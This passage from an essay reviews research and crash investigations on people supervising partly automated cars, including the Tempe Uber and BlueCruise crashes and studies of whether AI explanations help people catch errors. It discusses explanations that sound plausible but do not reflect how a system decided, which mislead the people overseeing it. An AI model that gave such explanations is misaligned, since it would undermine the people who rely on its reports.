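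Some drivers pass the time with a phone or the car's entertainment system. Others keep looking ahead while their minds wander. The paper *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* links this mind-wandering to the monotony of supervising. Mind-wandering is harder to detect because the driver's eyes may still be on the road.

### Reliable machines earn reliance

Researchers use "complacency" to mean monitoring a machine less closely than the task requires, typically because it has rarely failed. In its report on a fatal Uber crash in 2018, the NTSB cites evidence of complacency in simulated industrial plants, air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. People are worse at detecting failures when the system seldom fails, and they are more complacent in complex tasks than in simple ones.

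Automation bias, which is closely related to complacency, means relying on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. A complacent driver may stop looking at the road, while a driver with automation bias may look but take the lack of a dashboard warning as proof that the lane is clear. Crash investigators often use "overreliance" for both.

Relying on a reliable machine is reasonable, because checking takes effort and on almost every trip the driver finds nothing wrong. After months of uneventful driving, constant watching seems unnecessary, even though the owner's manual requires it.

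Whether a more reliable system is safer depends on how much less its driver watches it:

*uncaught failures per km = failures per km × share of failures the driver misses*

The following figures are made up, but show how the two factors can pull against each other.

| One failure every | Share the driver misses | One uncaught failure every |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 km | 1% | 100,000 km |
| 10,000 km | 20% | 50,000 km |
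| 100,000 km | 50% | 200,000 km |

The second system fails a tenth as often as the first but is twice as dangerous, because its driver has largely stopped watching. The third is the safest, although its driver misses half of its failures. More reliable automation can therefore increase or reduce the danger. The danger is greatest when a system is reliable enough that people stop watching it but still fails often enough to need watching.

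### The hardest part of the job, without the practice

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), writing mainly about industrial process plants. She argued that designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but can automate only the parts they understand well enough. The operator is left with the rest, along with the new jobs of monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails.

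Bainbridge thought people were badly suited to monitoring automated systems. Citing research on vigilance, she argued that even a motivated person cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. The operator must also judge whether the machine is working correctly, even though it was installed because it could do the job better than the operator.

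Taking over is harder still. Manual skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may no longer be good at controlling the plant by hand. Yet the operator is needed when something unusual has gone wrong, and handling that takes more skill than routine control. The operator also needs to know what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge noted that operators would arrive a quarter to half an hour before taking control to get a feel for the process, whereas the driver in the motorway example has seven seconds.

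She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human, may require the greatest investment in training. Companies have an incentive to spend less, because training an operator who rarely intervenes looks like a poor use of money.

Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested part of this argument in 1995. They asked people to choose routes for a car journey with the help of an expert system, a program that recommends decisions. Depending on the level of automation, the program played no role, gave advice, acted with the person's consent, acted unless the person objected, or acted fully automatically. Endsley and Kiris then made the program fail, so that participants had to choose for themselves.

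People took longer to decide after full automation than after making the choices themselves. They could still report the basic facts but understood their meaning less well. Keeping some control over the decisions reduced this loss of understanding. Endsley and Kiris thought the main cause was the change from actively working through the information to passively receiving it.

Their participants did not have to steer anything, so a loss of physical skill could not have caused the delay. The distinction matters for cars because skills fade over months or years, while a driver can lose track of traffic within seconds. Skill loss may become a serious problem for people who hardly ever drive manually, but it explains little about the crashes below, in which the drivers began to respond too late or never responded.

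### Looking straight at the obstacle

If inattention were the whole problem, making drivers look at the road would solve it. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 106 drivers in three experiments on a test track. The researchers, all from Volvo Cars, used automation that was highly reliable but needed supervision. After 30 minutes, the vehicle in front moved out of the lane, revealing either a stationary car or a garbage bag.

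Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28 per cent) still crashed while looking at the obstacle. Explicit instructions about the system's limits and the driver's responsibilities did not prevent these crashes either.

Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to an expectation mismatch. Someone driving manually who sees a stationary car ahead knows they have to brake, but someone supervising automation may expect the car to do it. The drivers who crashed had noticed the obstacle but hadn't understood that they needed to act themselves. Victor and colleagues therefore describe engagement as partly cognitive, because the driver has to recognise the need for action as well as see the threat.

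Waiting also seems reasonable to a driver who expects the car to respond, because braking at once may interrupt a system that was about to handle the situation.

The experiment is strong evidence that drivers can have their eyes on an obstacle, after being told the system has limits, and still hit it. But the 28 per cent is not an estimate of how often drivers would crash on a real road. With only 76 drivers, chance alone leaves a range of roughly 19 to 39 per cent, and people on a manufacturer's test track may assume that nobody would let them come to harm.

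*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, found a similar gap between seeing and acting. Automation did not significantly change how soon drivers first looked at a hazard, with one exception that the researchers suspected was due to chance. But when hazards developed, drivers using Level 2 automation began to brake or steer later than manual drivers, with less time left before a collision. Most manual drivers had acted before they were forced to.

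### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona, who was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. Uber was developing the system for driverless operation but still required an operator in the driver's seat to watch the road and intervene in emergencies, so in practice the operator had the role of a Level 2 driver.

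NTSB reconstructed the last six seconds from the car's data and an inward-facing camera.

| Time before impact | Automated system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 s | Has not yet detected the pedestrian | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 s | Detects the pedestrian about 107 metres away and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 s | Switches between "vehicle" and "other"; predicts no collision | Looking down |
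| 2.6 s | Classifies her as a bicycle; still predicts no collision | Looking down |
| 1.5 s | Classifies her as an unknown object partly in its lane; plans to steer round her | Looking down |
| 1.2 s | Classifies her as a bicycle in its path; holds back braking for one second | Looks up about 1 s before impact |
| 0.2 s | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 s | Disengages | Starts to steer left |
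| 0 s | Hits the pedestrian at 39 mph (63 km/h) | Has not braked |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The system had detected the pedestrian in good time, but each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking, to avoid violent reactions to false alarms. It relied on the operator to act during the delay, but the system did not alert the operator when the delay began.

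According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and start responding in time to prevent the crash. The manufacturers' test drivers in Favarò's data took over in 1.14 seconds on average, so an attentive operator would probably have responded in time. But 2 seconds is less than the 2.72-second average in Zhang's review, so Uber was relying on a fast response even from an attentive operator.

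This operator was not paying attention. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving looking down towards it. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. She later told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but its data showed no interaction.

The NTSB called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". That explanation is compatible with her having broken the rules. She had put the phone in place before setting off, so her attention did not gradually fade after half an hour of watching. But she had also completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode. On the previous lap that night, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road, and nothing had happened. Experience like this can teach people that breaking the rule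 is safe.

Uber's decisions made the lapse more likely and more dangerous. About five months earlier, it had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. Its supervisors rarely reviewed the inward-facing video, which could have shown that the operator was using her phone. Uber had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, that braking avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations.

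### The two BlueCruise crashes

Six years later, two crashes in the United States involved ordinary owners' cars. Both were 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain highways and monitors their gaze with a camera. The NTSB found that in both crashes, neither the driver nor the car braked or steered to avoid the collision.

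The first crash happened in San Antonio, Texas, on 24 February 2024 at 9.48 p.m. The Ford was travelling at 74.7 mph (120 km/h, as in the motorway example) on a straight, lit road, and a Honda was standing still in its lane. The Ford's driver had a clear view of the Honda's position from about 400 metres away, or 12 seconds. Another driver, who was controlling her speed manually, had just changed lanes to avoid the Honda. The Ford hit it and killed the Honda's driver.

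The Ford's driver had been following directions to a charging station on the car's central screen. The camera system recorded where he looked in the last five seconds:

| Where he looked, in order | Duration |
|---|---|
| Central screen | 1.4 s |
| Road | 0.4 s |
| Central screen | 1.6 s |
| Road | 0.4 s |
| Central screen | 1.0 s |
| Road | 0.2 s |

The driver looked at the road for one second in total, never for more than 0.4 seconds at a time. He told the police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." In an earlier simulator experiment that the NTSB cites, drivers who had looked away for more than 1.6 seconds took an average of 2 seconds to respond to a hazard and crashed more often. Those who had looked away for less than 1.1 seconds took 1.5 seconds and did not crash.

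Drivers also had reason to expect more of the car than it could do. At speeds above 65 mph, the adaptive cruise control did not slow down for vehicles that its sensors had never detected moving. Ford designed it this way because it was concerned about false alarms. The owner's manual warned that the system had limits, but did not mention this one. Even an owner who had read the whole manual could have seen the Honda and expected the car to slow down, as in the Volvo experiment.

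The second crash happened in Philadelphia on 3 March 2024 at 3.16 a.m. The Ford was travelling at 72.4 mph through roadworks with a limit of 45 mph. It hit a stationary Hyundai, whose driver had stopped to help the driver of a disabled Toyota, and pushed it into the Toyota. The drivers of the Hyundai and the Toyota both died. At the Ford's speed, its driver had a clear view of the Hyundai for at most about five seconds, perhaps less because another car had swerved out of the way shortly before. At the speed limit, the clear view would have lasted 7.9 seconds.

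The NTSB estimated the Ford driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, around twice Pennsylvania's legal limit of 0.08. A blood test also found the active ingredient of cannabis. The monitoring system recorded her as looking at the windshield throughout the last five seconds before the crash. But a photograph it took two seconds before the crash showed her holding a dark object resembling a phone near the top of the steering wheel.

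Her alcohol level makes this crash alone weak evidence about automation, since drunk drivers also hit stationary cars when driving manually. The San Antonio crash is better evidence because police found no signs of intoxication in the Ford's driver. Even there, the NTSB inferred overreliance. Drivers also look at navigation screens in cars with no automation, and nobody can know whether this driver would have looked for as long while steering. The NTSB supports its inference with studies on real roads, in which drivers using Level 2 systems used phones and screens more than manual drivers and looked away from the road for longer.

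### A monitor that a glance could reset

BlueCruise was supposed to detect such lapses. It warned drivers who looked away from the road for five seconds without a break, but looking back for just 0.2 seconds reset the timer. A driver could in principle look away for 4.8 seconds, look back for 0.2, and repeat this indefinitely without getting a warning, despite looking away 96 per cent of the time. At the San Antonio car's speed, a car would travel about 160 metres each time the driver looked away.

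The San Antonio driver's glances away were shorter, but they had the same effect. The system classed him as attentive throughout the last five seconds, with medium to high confidence. But NTSB calculated from these data and two earlier warnings that he had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. The timer measured only the current glance away, so it could not detect a pattern of repeated glances.

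In Philadelphia, the problem was the camera's position on the steering column. It faced the driver and could not see an object held between the top of the wheel and the windshield. NTSB investigators recreated the driver's posture in another Mach-E and asked a test driver to look directly at a phone held in that position. Whether he held it upright or sideways, the system recorded him as looking at the road. The investigators could not examine the crash driver's phone, so they could show only that she could have used it without a warning and probably did.

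Both failures come from measuring attention by where the driver is looking. A better camera could have detected the phone, but it would still have difficulty detecting that a driver is looking at the road while thinking about something else, or sees the obstacle but expects the car to stop.

### What drivers learn from reminders

When a system reminds drivers to pay attention, they learn how to make the reminder stop, which may be easier than paying attention. Many Level 2 systems have required drivers to turn the steering wheel slightly now and then to prove they are holding it. In *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, a study of drivers' own accounts, one driver described forgetting "the nudging" while listening to music or on a call, until the car beeped and prompted them to take over. Another found it hard to show that their hands were on the wheel without accidentally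 switching off the automation.

These drivers had come to treat the nudge as a separate chore. Someone can do it during a phone call without looking up, and the system may not detect an attentive driver who holds the wheel lightly. Some drivers cheat, so the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, now tests whether attaching a weight to the wheel can defeat the check. In Philadelphia, the NTSB thought the driver had probably held her phone where she did to avoid warnings. She had received one 26 seconds before the crash.

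The San Antonio driver received two warnings, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. Each would have stopped once he looked at the road, but three seconds after the second one he was looking at the screen again. The warnings briefly drew his eyes to the road without changing what he was doing. These accounts show how drivers can adapt to a reminder, but not how many do.

### The failures that people catch

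Crash reports give a bleak picture partly because nobody investigates the crashes that drivers prevent. Ford reported 35 crashes involving its Level 2 systems to the American regulator between July 2021 and December 2025. The NTSB thinks such reports are incomplete, and they don't show how often drivers corrected the system in time. Wang and Zhou's recordings contain thousands of interventions, many started by the drivers. Even in the Volvo experiment, 55 of the 76 drivers avoided the obstacle.

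People who have stopped watching can also respond promptly when prompted. About 19 minutes before the Tempe crash, Uber's system sounded an alert because it was disengaging, and the same operator took control three seconds later. During the San Antonio trip, alerts in the Ford twice prompted the driver to put his hands on the wheel, and he did so within two seconds each time. Both people were capable of taking over, but they failed to notice on their own that they needed to.

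Training can help drivers notice failures by teaching them when one is likely. DeGuzman (2019), in *Driver Gaze Behaviour*, trained 16 people to identify situations that their automation could not handle, then compared these predictable failures with unpredictable ones, such as a mechanical fault or a software error. In the 30 seconds before a predictable failure, drivers changed where they looked. They also put their hands on the wheel and took over sooner than in an unpredictable failure.

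This is encouraging, but all 16 participants had the training, so the comparison cannot show how well they would have done without it. They also knew the experiment was about failures, so they had good reason to expect one. The result is consistent with the Volvo experiment, where general instructions about the system's limits did not prevent crashes. Drivers who know that the system cannot handle a particular kind of junction can prepare when they see one, but a general warning about limits doesn't help them identify where to prepare.

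Close supervision may also help. After the Tempe crash, Uber put a second operator back in each car and installed cameras that alerted both the operator and a supervisor when the operator looked away for several seconds. NTSB judged that these changes began to address the problem, but did not measure their effect. Uber also expanded its training, although its operators, including the one in Tempe, had already been taught to expect pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks. The Tempe operator was looking at her phone when one appeared.

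## What do explanations add, and where do they stop helping?

Explanations given beforehand have had mixed results so far. Drivers in Russell's study and many in the Volvo experiment made mistakes despite advance information, while trained drivers in DeGuzman's study prepared for the failures they could predict. An explanation's content and timing both affect which steps of a correction it can help with.

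### What an explanation can contain

Different kinds of explanation help with different steps and make different demands on the driver's attention.

| Content | Example | Steps it can help with | Cost to the driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system is doing or detecting | "Car is braking", or boxes drawn round detected vehicles | Noticing, if the driver compares it with the road | A second of listening, or repeated glances |
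| Why | "Obstacle ahead" | Noticing and understanding | A second of listening, then a look at the road |
| What it will do next | A line showing the planned path | Understanding and choosing | Repeated glances |
| How sure it is | A confidence score | Noticing, if confidence drops before the failure | Repeated glances, and deciding how low is too low |

Spoken explanations have to be very short. In the motorway example, the driver spends two seconds understanding the situation and choosing what to do, so an explanation can save at most two seconds. At an ordinary speaking rate of about 150 words a minute, five words take that long to say. A driver who waits for the end of a longer message loses more time than the message can save. Drivers can look and move while they listen, so a few extra words may do no harm, but a full sentence risks slowing them down.

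The timing of an explanation matters as much as its length. Drivers may have read the owner's manual months before they need its explanation. An explanation given with a takeover request is fresh in the driver's mind but competes with the road for attention. One given afterwards is too late for that event, though it may prepare the driver for the next. *Timing Matters* summarises an experiment by Chen and colleagues (2024) on AI systems in general, in which explanations before an action helped people anticipate bias and explanations afterwards helped them understand what had happened. People judged most accurately how far to trust the system when they received both kinds of explanation.

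### "Car is braking" or "Obstacle ahead"

For *Why did my car just do that?* (2014), Koo, Kwac and colleagues had 64 students drive a 12-kilometre course in a simulator. The students drove by hand, but the car braked automatically when something like a jaywalker suddenly appeared. About a second before it braked, one group heard "Car is braking", another heard "Obstacle ahead", a third heard "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead", and a fourth heard nothing.

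Students who heard only what the car was doing drove worst, running over the edge of the road 2.81 times on average. Those who heard both the action and the reason did so 1.06 times. Hearing only the reason made no difference compared with silence. Koo and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that "Car is braking" encourages drivers to leave the situation to the car. This resembles the expectation mismatch in the Volvo experiment.

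The students accepted the system more readily when they heard the reason. The combined message went with the safest driving but also made them the most anxious and annoyed, so a manufacturer that chose its messages by asking customers what they liked might reject the safest one.

This is weak evidence about safety. Koo and colleagues compared six measures of driving, including collisions and missed stop signs, and only excursions over the road edge differed significantly. If the messages had no effect, six independent tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold would still produce at least one significant result about a quarter of the time. The experiment also involved no takeovers, because the students were steering throughout. It shows how messages might affect someone who is already driving, alongside an automatic brake.

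### Before the action or after it

*Look Who's Talking Now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019) varied the timing of explanations. The 32 participants took four drives in a simulated Level 4 car, which did all the driving. In one drive, the car explained each unexpected manoeuvre seven seconds beforehand, with messages such as "Rerouting, traffic reported ahead." In another, it gave the explanation within a second after the manoeuvre. A third drive had no explanations, and in the fourth the car explained the manoeuvre it planned and then asked for permission.

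Du and colleagues found that participants trusted an automated car most when it explained its actions beforehand. Averaged across early and late explanations, trust was no higher than with no explanation. Anxiety and mental workload did not differ significantly between any of the drives. Being able to refuse a manoeuvre did not raise trust ratings either, and participants rated the car that asked for permission as less intelligent than the one that only announced its plans.

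Part of the difference may come from the situations, because each drive had different events. The early explanations covered an oversized vehicle, heavy traffic and an approaching police car, while one of the late ones covered a truck that stopped abruptly. More importantly for this subject, nobody took over from the car, and the participants knew they would not have to, so the experiment measured how passengers feel about a car's explanations.

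The experiment by Körber and colleagues (2018), which Du and colleagues discuss, did include takeovers. Forty people in a simulator each experienced three takeover requests, and half of them received an explanation of the reason afterwards. Those people felt they understood the system and the takeovers better, but they did not trust or accept the system more. Their trust fell after a takeover caused by roadworks, while the other group's did not. That may have been a sensible response, since they had just learnt that the car could not handle roadworks. Their feeling that they understood one takeover does not show how well they would handle the next.

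*Why Do I Have to Take Over Control?* (Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations closer to the moment of takeover. The 23 participants played a game on a tablet while a simulated car drove towards roadworks. In every drive, a beep fifteen seconds before the roadworks told them to take over. Some drives had only the beep. Others added an explanation after the beep, or a warning fifteen seconds before the beep, with or without an explanation.

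The explanation described another road user's dangerous behaviour. One version mentioned a red car's recent lane changes, suggested that its driver might be ill or drunk, and repeated that the participant had to take over before the roadworks. In English, this version is 35 words long and takes about 14 seconds to say, which would have left a driver who listened to the end about one second to take over.

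Some participants found the explanation after the beep distracting. One said they had known to take over when they heard the beep, but "then I forgot because the explanation distracted me." Participants mainly wanted more notice. Thirteen of the 23 preferred an early warning with an explanation, and 16 liked the beep alone least. But the early warning was almost as popular without an explanation, and the difference was not significant.

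Wiehr and colleagues asked about preferences, trust and workload, and did not report takeover times. They cite an earlier experiment in which early spoken and visual explanations of a suitable manoeuvre led to faster responses and left drivers further from a collision. This kind of result would show that an explanation helped someone choose and act. That benefit depends on the car having information early enough about what is coming. Wiehr and colleagues point out that a car can have information about roadworks thirty seconds ahead, but cannot realistically predict that another driver will run a red light.

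### Trust, comfort and taking over

Researchers often measure trust because they want people to accept automated cars, but a driver who trusts the car more may be slower to correct it. *Do you trust me?*, a study of how drivers respond to automatic evasive manoeuvres, cites earlier research in which drivers with higher trust took longer to take over or did nothing. In *Under pressure*, which simulated a ransomware attack and a screen failure in an automated car, drivers who did not resume control after a failure reported higher trust than those who did.

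These are correlations, and either factor could influence the other. Someone who does nothing and comes to no harm has a reason to trust the car more afterwards. Still, an increase in trust is not evidence that an explanation has made takeovers safer, and it could be a warning sign if the system hasn't become more reliable.

People can also feel better informed than they are. In an online study with 225 participants, Colley, Gruler and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the Design of Information Presentation in Take-Over Requests in Automated Vehicles*, compared eight ways of presenting information at a takeover against a baseline with no display. Subjective ratings were higher with the displays, but abstract information did not improve objective situation awareness. The study provides little evidence about takeover times, because watching a monitor is much easier than driving, but it casts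 doubt on studies that measure drivers' awareness only by asking how aware they felt.

An explanation may make an unreliable system harder to recognise. In *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, drivers of a simulated Level 3 car had an assistant whose information was either always accurate or only 67 per cent accurate. When the assistant gave information on demand, drivers obeyed fewer takeover requests from the less accurate version. When it volunteered both what was happening and why, they obeyed both versions about equally. That could be useful when a request is genuine, because ignoring it is dangerous, but it is less desirable if the driver is supposed to judge whether the system is right.

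### Showing drivers what the car has missed

Unlike a confidence score, a display of what the car detects might reveal a silent failure, because the driver can compare the display with the road. If the display shows a box round every vehicle but not round the pedestrian ahead, the driver can infer that the car has missed the pedestrian.

*From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 48 drivers in a moving simulator. One group saw boxes around everything the car detected, projected onto the view of the road. Another saw a green line showing the car's planned path for the next three to five seconds. A third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. Each driver faced six silent failures, in which no alarm sounded and either the box was missing or the green line ran straight into the hazard. The hazard, or a clue to it such as a parked van that could hide a pedestrian,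 was visible for 8 to 15 seconds.

The boxes raised drivers' ratings of their own situation awareness by 0.61 points, on a scale where the average was 5.2. The green line raised trust, even though it had just led into a hazard six times. Drivers who saw both rated their awareness lower than those who saw only the boxes. Wang and colleagues suspect that the extra information overloaded them.

Drivers took over in time in 186 of the 218 events analysed (85 per cent). The type of display had no significant effect on whether they did so, or on how much time they had left when they took over. Conditions outside the car mattered far more. Drivers had about 1.1 seconds more left when the hazard was in plain view than when something hid it, and about 0.6 seconds less at night than by day. These differences are large, given that the average time left was only 1.1 seconds.

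Wang and colleagues nonetheless argue that the displays helped indirectly. They fitted a statistical model that splits a display's effect on success into two parts:

*total effect = effect through situation awareness + effect by any other route*

The part of the effect that came through awareness was positive and significant for all three displays. For the boxes it was 0.43 on the model's scale, and the rest of the effect was close to zero. For the green line it was 0.33, but the rest was −0.34, so the two nearly cancelled out. The −0.34 is too uncertain to show that the line did harm, but the 0.33 does not show that it helped drivers overall.

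Another weakness of the indirect effect is that drivers rated their awareness after each event, when they already knew how it had ended. A driver who has just avoided a pedestrian is likely to remember having been alert, so success may have raised the ratings, even if awareness also contributed to success. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the outcome can influence such ratings.

With twelve drivers per display, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The boxes remain the most promising idea here because the car doesn't have to detect its own error, although the driver must notice when a box is missing. The participants had practised with a silent failure beforehand and then experienced six in one drive, so they had much more reason to keep checking than an owner who has seen the boxes appear correctly for a year.

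### A transparent model and three bathrooms

Experiments on decision support have tested more directly whether understanding a machine helps people catch its mistakes. The participants aren't driving and usually have no deadline, so if an explanation fails to help them, lack of time is not the reason.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a computer model. The model was a weighted sum of either two or eight features of an apartment. Some people saw the weights, including $350,000 for each bathroom, while others saw only the predicted price. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions, so only the presentation of the model could explain differences between the groups.

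People could predict the output of the clear two-feature model better than that of the other versions. But they did not follow it more closely on ordinary apartments, even though doing so would have improved their estimates.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ended their first experiment with an apartment chosen to make the model err. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it far too high because of the bathrooms. People who could see the model's weights stayed closer to the wrong price than people who could not, even though seeing the weights might be expected to help them spot the problem. The researchers got the same result in a second experiment with prices scaled down to typical American levels.

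Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude from their next two experiments that the weights had probably overloaded people, who then failed to notice the apartment's strange layout. In the third experiment, people estimated all the prices themselves before they saw the model, and those with a clear model then corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some people saw a note pointing out that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of the clear models essentially disappeared.

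The explanation made people better at predicting what the machine would do, but less likely to notice that something was wrong with the case in front of them. A short note about the apartment helped them more than seeing the full workings of the model. The equivalent in a car would be a warning such as "Unusual road layout", but a system can only give that warning if it recognises the layout as unusual.

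### Better judgement or more agreement?

Many earlier experiments had found that people make more accurate decisions when an AI system explains its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in these experiments was usually much better at the task than the people were, so anything that made people agree with it would raise their accuracy. In one such experiment on fake hotel reviews, people were right 51 per cent of the time alone and 75 per cent with the AI's help. The AI alone was right 87 per cent of the time, so leaving the decisions to it would have been more accurate than either.

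Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks that people and the AI did about equally well. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. All the assisted groups saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words that supported the answer.

On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82 per cent and the AI scored 84. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence scored 89 per cent, better than either alone. When they also saw an explanation, they scored 88 per cent, which was not a significant difference. On the other two tasks, adding explanations also brought no significant gain over showing the AI's answer and confidence alone.

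The overall score hides two opposite changes. Explanations tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, because they made people more likely to agree with it in both cases. The score is a weighted average:

*accuracy = share AI gets right × accuracy on those + share AI gets wrong × accuracy on those*

When an AI is right 84 per cent of the time, a gain of one percentage point in people's accuracy on the cases it gets right makes up for a loss of more than five points on the cases it gets wrong. That gain doesn't help a person who has to correct a silent failure, because the system is wrong by definition and only their accuracy on its wrong answers matters. An explanation that leaves overall accuracy unchanged could therefore make a person considerably worse as a fallback.

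The book reviews were an exception, because people corrected the AI slightly more often when they saw an explanation. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on this task without help. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learnt to rely on the AI less after seeing a few obvious errors. Supervisors of a very reliable system rarely see such errors, so they have few chances to learn this.

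The confidence scores deserve some credit, but how much is unclear because every assisted group saw them. The conditions were also favourable, since seven of the AI's eight mistakes on each set of 50 reviews were among the 25 answers with the lowest confidence scores. Someone who double-checked only those 25 could have caught all but one of the mistakes. The remaining mistake had a high confidence score, so, like a silent failure, it gave users no warning.

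### When an explanation makes checking cheap

Explanations can sometimes reduce overreliance. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) cites experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) and de Jong and colleagues (2025) in which the researchers tailored explanations to the task so that people could check the AI more easily. People then relied on it less when it was wrong and performed better overall.

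A simple calculation can account for both these results and the disappointing ones. Checking an answer is worth the effort if

*cost of checking < chance of a mistake × cost of missing it*

Suppose, with made-up figures, that an AI is wrong one time in ten and that missing a mistake is as bad for a worker as 60 seconds of extra work. Checking an answer is then worth up to six seconds of the worker's time. If checking takes 20 seconds, the worker will sensibly accept every answer. An explanation that cuts this to four seconds makes checking worthwhile. But an explanation that only adds reasons to believe the answer doesn't make checking faster, and it lowers the worker's estimate of the chance of a mistake.

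The highlighted words in Bansal's experiment were of this second kind, because people still had to read the whole review to find out whether it turned negative at the end. Similarly, knowing how much a bathroom adds to the price did not make it easier to value an apartment with three bathrooms.

In a car, a single check is already easy, because one glance shows whether the lane is clear. Supervision is demanding because the driver has to repeat that glance thousands of times and almost always finds nothing. An explanation could reduce the number of glances only if drivers could rely on it to know when to look, and in a silent failure they cannot. The result from Vasconcelos and colleagues is therefore useful mainly to people who check individual answers, such as a doctor reviewing a diagnosis.

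Buijsman also cites an experiment by Spatola (2024) in which people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot. Those who saw only its answers relied on it more than those who saw explanations, and continued to do so after its accuracy dropped. This is the opposite of what Bansal and colleagues found. A step-by-step solution to a puzzle may be easier to check than a highlighted word, which would explain the different results, but the experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

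Buijsman also argues that many of the disappointing results reveal little about the value of understanding, because the explanations were poor. People who saw them were no better at predicting what the AI would do, so they had apparently not understood it. This is a fair point about much of the research, but it is harder to apply to the apartment experiments. People there did understand the clear two-feature model better, yet the clear models as a group still made them worse at correcting a model's biggest mistake.

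### Explanations that sound right

An explanation is faithful if it reflects how the system reached its output, but many explanations only approximate this. The highlighted words in Bansal's review tasks came from LIME, a method that takes an answer the AI has already given and estimates how much each word influenced it. Such an estimate can look sensible and still miss what the AI relied on.

Bansal and colleagues wrote their own explanations for the law school questions because they found no automatic method that gave reasonable ones. They shortened the explanations in a test preparation book and wrote supporting arguments in the same style for the wrong options. None of this text reflected the AI's reasoning. When the AI chose a wrong option, participants who saw a well-written argument for it did worse than those who saw only the AI's confidence.

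Plausible but false explanations are a particular danger with systems that can produce fluent text. A person under time pressure can judge whether an explanation makes sense, but cannot check whether it describes how the system actually reached its decision. If it doesn't, the explanation reassures people when they ought to intervene.

An explanation can also be faithful to a system that is wrong. In Tempe, a faithful display 2.6 seconds before the crash would have shown a bicycle and no predicted collision. The operator might have learnt more from watching the label change from "vehicle" to "other" and back over the preceding seconds, because a system that keeps reclassifying an object probably can't identify it reliably. But she would have had to be watching the display, and someone looking up from a phone would do better to look at the road.

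### The case for explainability

Some philosophers think the demand for explanations is misplaced. Durán and Jongsma argue that doctors can be justified in relying on an opaque medical system if it is reliable enough. London makes a similar argument, noting that doctors have often used treatments that worked before anyone knew why. If doctors choose a less accurate system because it explains its results, the additional diseases it misses can harm patients.

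Buijsman argues in *Minds and Machines* that even if outcomes are what matter, an AI system's accuracy does not determine them when a person makes the final decision. In one experiment he cites, people tried to identify fake hotel reviews with help from an AI that was right 86 per cent of the time. They scored 53.9 per cent with its help and 55.5 per cent without it, because they relied on it too little and mostly stuck to their own answers when it disagreed. In another, 181 professional recruiters relied too much on an AI that was 85 per cent accurate, and they put in less effort and made worse decisions than with one that was 75 per cent accurate.

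Buijsman argues that good explanations should help with both problems by letting people see whether the system used the right evidence in a sensible way. They also help after a decision, because someone refused a loan needs to know the reasoning to challenge it, and engineers can fix a fault more precisely if they know its cause. He also cites other philosophers who argue that people are entitled to reasons for decisions about their lives, whether or not the reasons improve the outcome.

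He acknowledges that the evidence that explanations improve reliance is thin, and that current methods often fail to make systems understandable. He also concedes that if an opaque system still leads to better results overall, there is no argument against using it based on outcomes.

Buijsman's starting point applies fully to driving, where a more reliable car can be more dangerous if its driver stops watching. But his case for better explanations as the remedy for poor reliance is based on people who had time to think. A recruiter can reread an application, whereas the San Antonio driver had 12 seconds. His argument gives no reason to expect that an explanation would have saved the driver time or made them look up from the screen.

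Explanations are much more useful for correcting mistakes later. The investigators' explanation of why the Tempe car failed to predict the pedestrian's path came far too late to help the operator, but engineers could use it to identify what to repair before another car faced a similar situation.

Buijsman recommends avoiding arrangements in which the AI makes the decision and a person merely checks it, rather than attaching an explanation to every opaque system. One alternative he cites is a breast cancer screening trial in which a radiologist and an AI examined the same images independently, and either could send a patient for further tests. The radiologist had their own task and did not have to monitor the AI for mistakes. A Level 2 driver has little to do except monitor the system, so Buijsman's reasoning is a stronger argument against that role than for putting more information on the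 dashboard.

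## What does a person need besides understanding?

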